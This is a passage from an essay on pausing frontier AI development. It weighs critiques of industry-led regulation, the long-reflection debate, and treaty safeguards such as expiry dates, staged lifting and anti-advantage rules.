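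In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about government. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf points out that embedded supervisors work in banking because the government requires them. He predicts that an evaluator who had a desk at Anthropic but earned much less than its staff would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud.

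Amodei answered the general charge in a post on X, calling it a false choice to say that AI must either be controlled by a few regulated companies or be distributed widely. He also noted that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

That exemption protects companies only while they stay small. Suppose auditors, tests and secure buildings cost every frontier developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, while a challenger with $500 million would spend 20 per cent, just as it came close enough to compete. This disparity would arise whatever Amodei intended. Governments could prevent much of it by paying for the tests themselves or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

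A shared ceiling on capabilities would help challengers catch up, including dangerous ones. PauseAI considers the possibility that a pause would give many less careful companies time to reach the frontier, and replies that nobody would be allowed to build unsafe AI afterwards. That holds only if the conditions for ending the pause prevent unsafe development. A designer who wants both fair competition and few dangerous developers will have to compromise on both.

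Leading states face a similar charge. China fears permanent second place, and most countries have no frontier developer at all. Malaysia's complaint about the NPT would apply to any AI agreement that let two countries keep powerful systems while forbidding them to everyone else.

Supporters of a pause can reply that those countries may be worse off without one, because the winner of the race might gain so much power that nobody could challenge it again. That is a good reason for weaker states to prefer a pause, but it doesn't oblige them to accept whatever terms the leaders offer. The NPT promised members without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee weaker states access to the models that remain in use.

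### The long reflection

Some philosophers have defended a much longer wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best. He and William MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*. In an early description, MacAskill and his colleagues imagined it might last tens of thousands of years.

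MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the time spent on a decision should be in proportion to how long its effects will last. People may spend a few minutes choosing a restaurant for the evening, but months choosing a career. Civilisation could last for millions of years or more, so it would be worth spending centuries on a decision that fixed its values or determined how people settled other stars. This resembles the economists' case for waiting before an irreversible step, but on a far larger scale.

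In a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that stopping everyone from making large, irreversible changes for so long would require a very strong central authority. That authority would have to suppress competition and innovation, and the people in charge might never let the period end. A related worry is that people learn which ways of life are good partly by trying them, so a society that only discussed its future might learn little.

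Ord expects most people to carry on with other things during the long reflection, including science and the pursuit of prosperity and justice. Only choices that could permanently damage humanity's prospects would have to wait. But somebody would have to decide which choices those are, and the list could grow. Officials might disagree, for example, about whether a new energy source or a settlement on Mars is harmless or irreversible.

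MacAskill accepts part of the problem, describing a *lock-in paradox* in which people may need to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. He would protect things such as free debate and cultural variety so that people could keep changing their minds. This addresses the fear of uniformity better than the fear of central power, because any authority strong enough to protect variety might also be able to abolish it.

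A very long pause would also be hard to sustain. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century. To have an even chance of surviving for 10,000 years, its yearly risk would have to be below about 0.007 per cent. No government has come close to being that stable. An authority that was would be extremely hard to remove, which is what Hanson fears.

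Delaying some AI decisions doesn't commit anyone to the long reflection. MacAskill's proposed convention would last a month, and AI advisers might let people do much of their thinking faster. But a convention that kept extending a ban on space claims would in effect be starting a long reflection on that subject, and the delegates should have to make that decision openly.

### Safeguards to write in at the start

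The parties should agree on the safeguards while they still don't know who will benefit from prolonging the pause.

**Expiry dates.** The pause, the organisation that runs it and any special privileges should each have an end date. The organisation's budget should run out unless the parties renew it in a separate vote, so that its staff can't survive simply by keeping the pause alive. A clause based on the rising majorities above might read:

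> *This pause ends after twelve months. The parties may extend it by six months with three votes of five, by another six with four votes, and after that only with all five. Each extension must name the unfinished work and the person responsible for it.*

For an extremely dangerous activity, the parties may prefer a ban that continues by default. They should then schedule regular votes on it, allow it to be lifted without a unanimous vote, and require a decision once the panel issues its report.

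Delegates who can choose only between a complete ban and complete freedom may keep the ban out of caution. They could instead lift the ban in stages, permitting medical research inside secure data centres first, then limited sales, and then larger training runs. Each stage should have its own test and a way to reverse it quickly. The failed whaling compromise suggests that delegates should agree on the stages in advance, before one side comes to see any relaxation as a defeat.

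Countries without frontier developers, smaller companies and the public should have representatives with votes. Extending the pause could require a majority among the leading states and a majority among all the others, so that neither group could extend it alone. Others may try to influence these votes, though. Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* accuses Japan of recruiting new members to the Commission and giving them aid in return for votes. Secret ballots would make it harder for a buyer to check that a government had voted as promised, but they would also hide that vote from the government's own citizens.

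The agreement should prevent anyone from using the pause to gain an advantage. Besides limiting stored chips, it should forbid leading developers to buy their closest competitors or sign customers to long exclusive contracts. For claims to territory or resources, it could follow the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Seven countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels those claims, and nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. Under the same rule, a company that landed mining robots on an asteroid during the Waiting Agreement would have no better right to the asteroid when the conference met.
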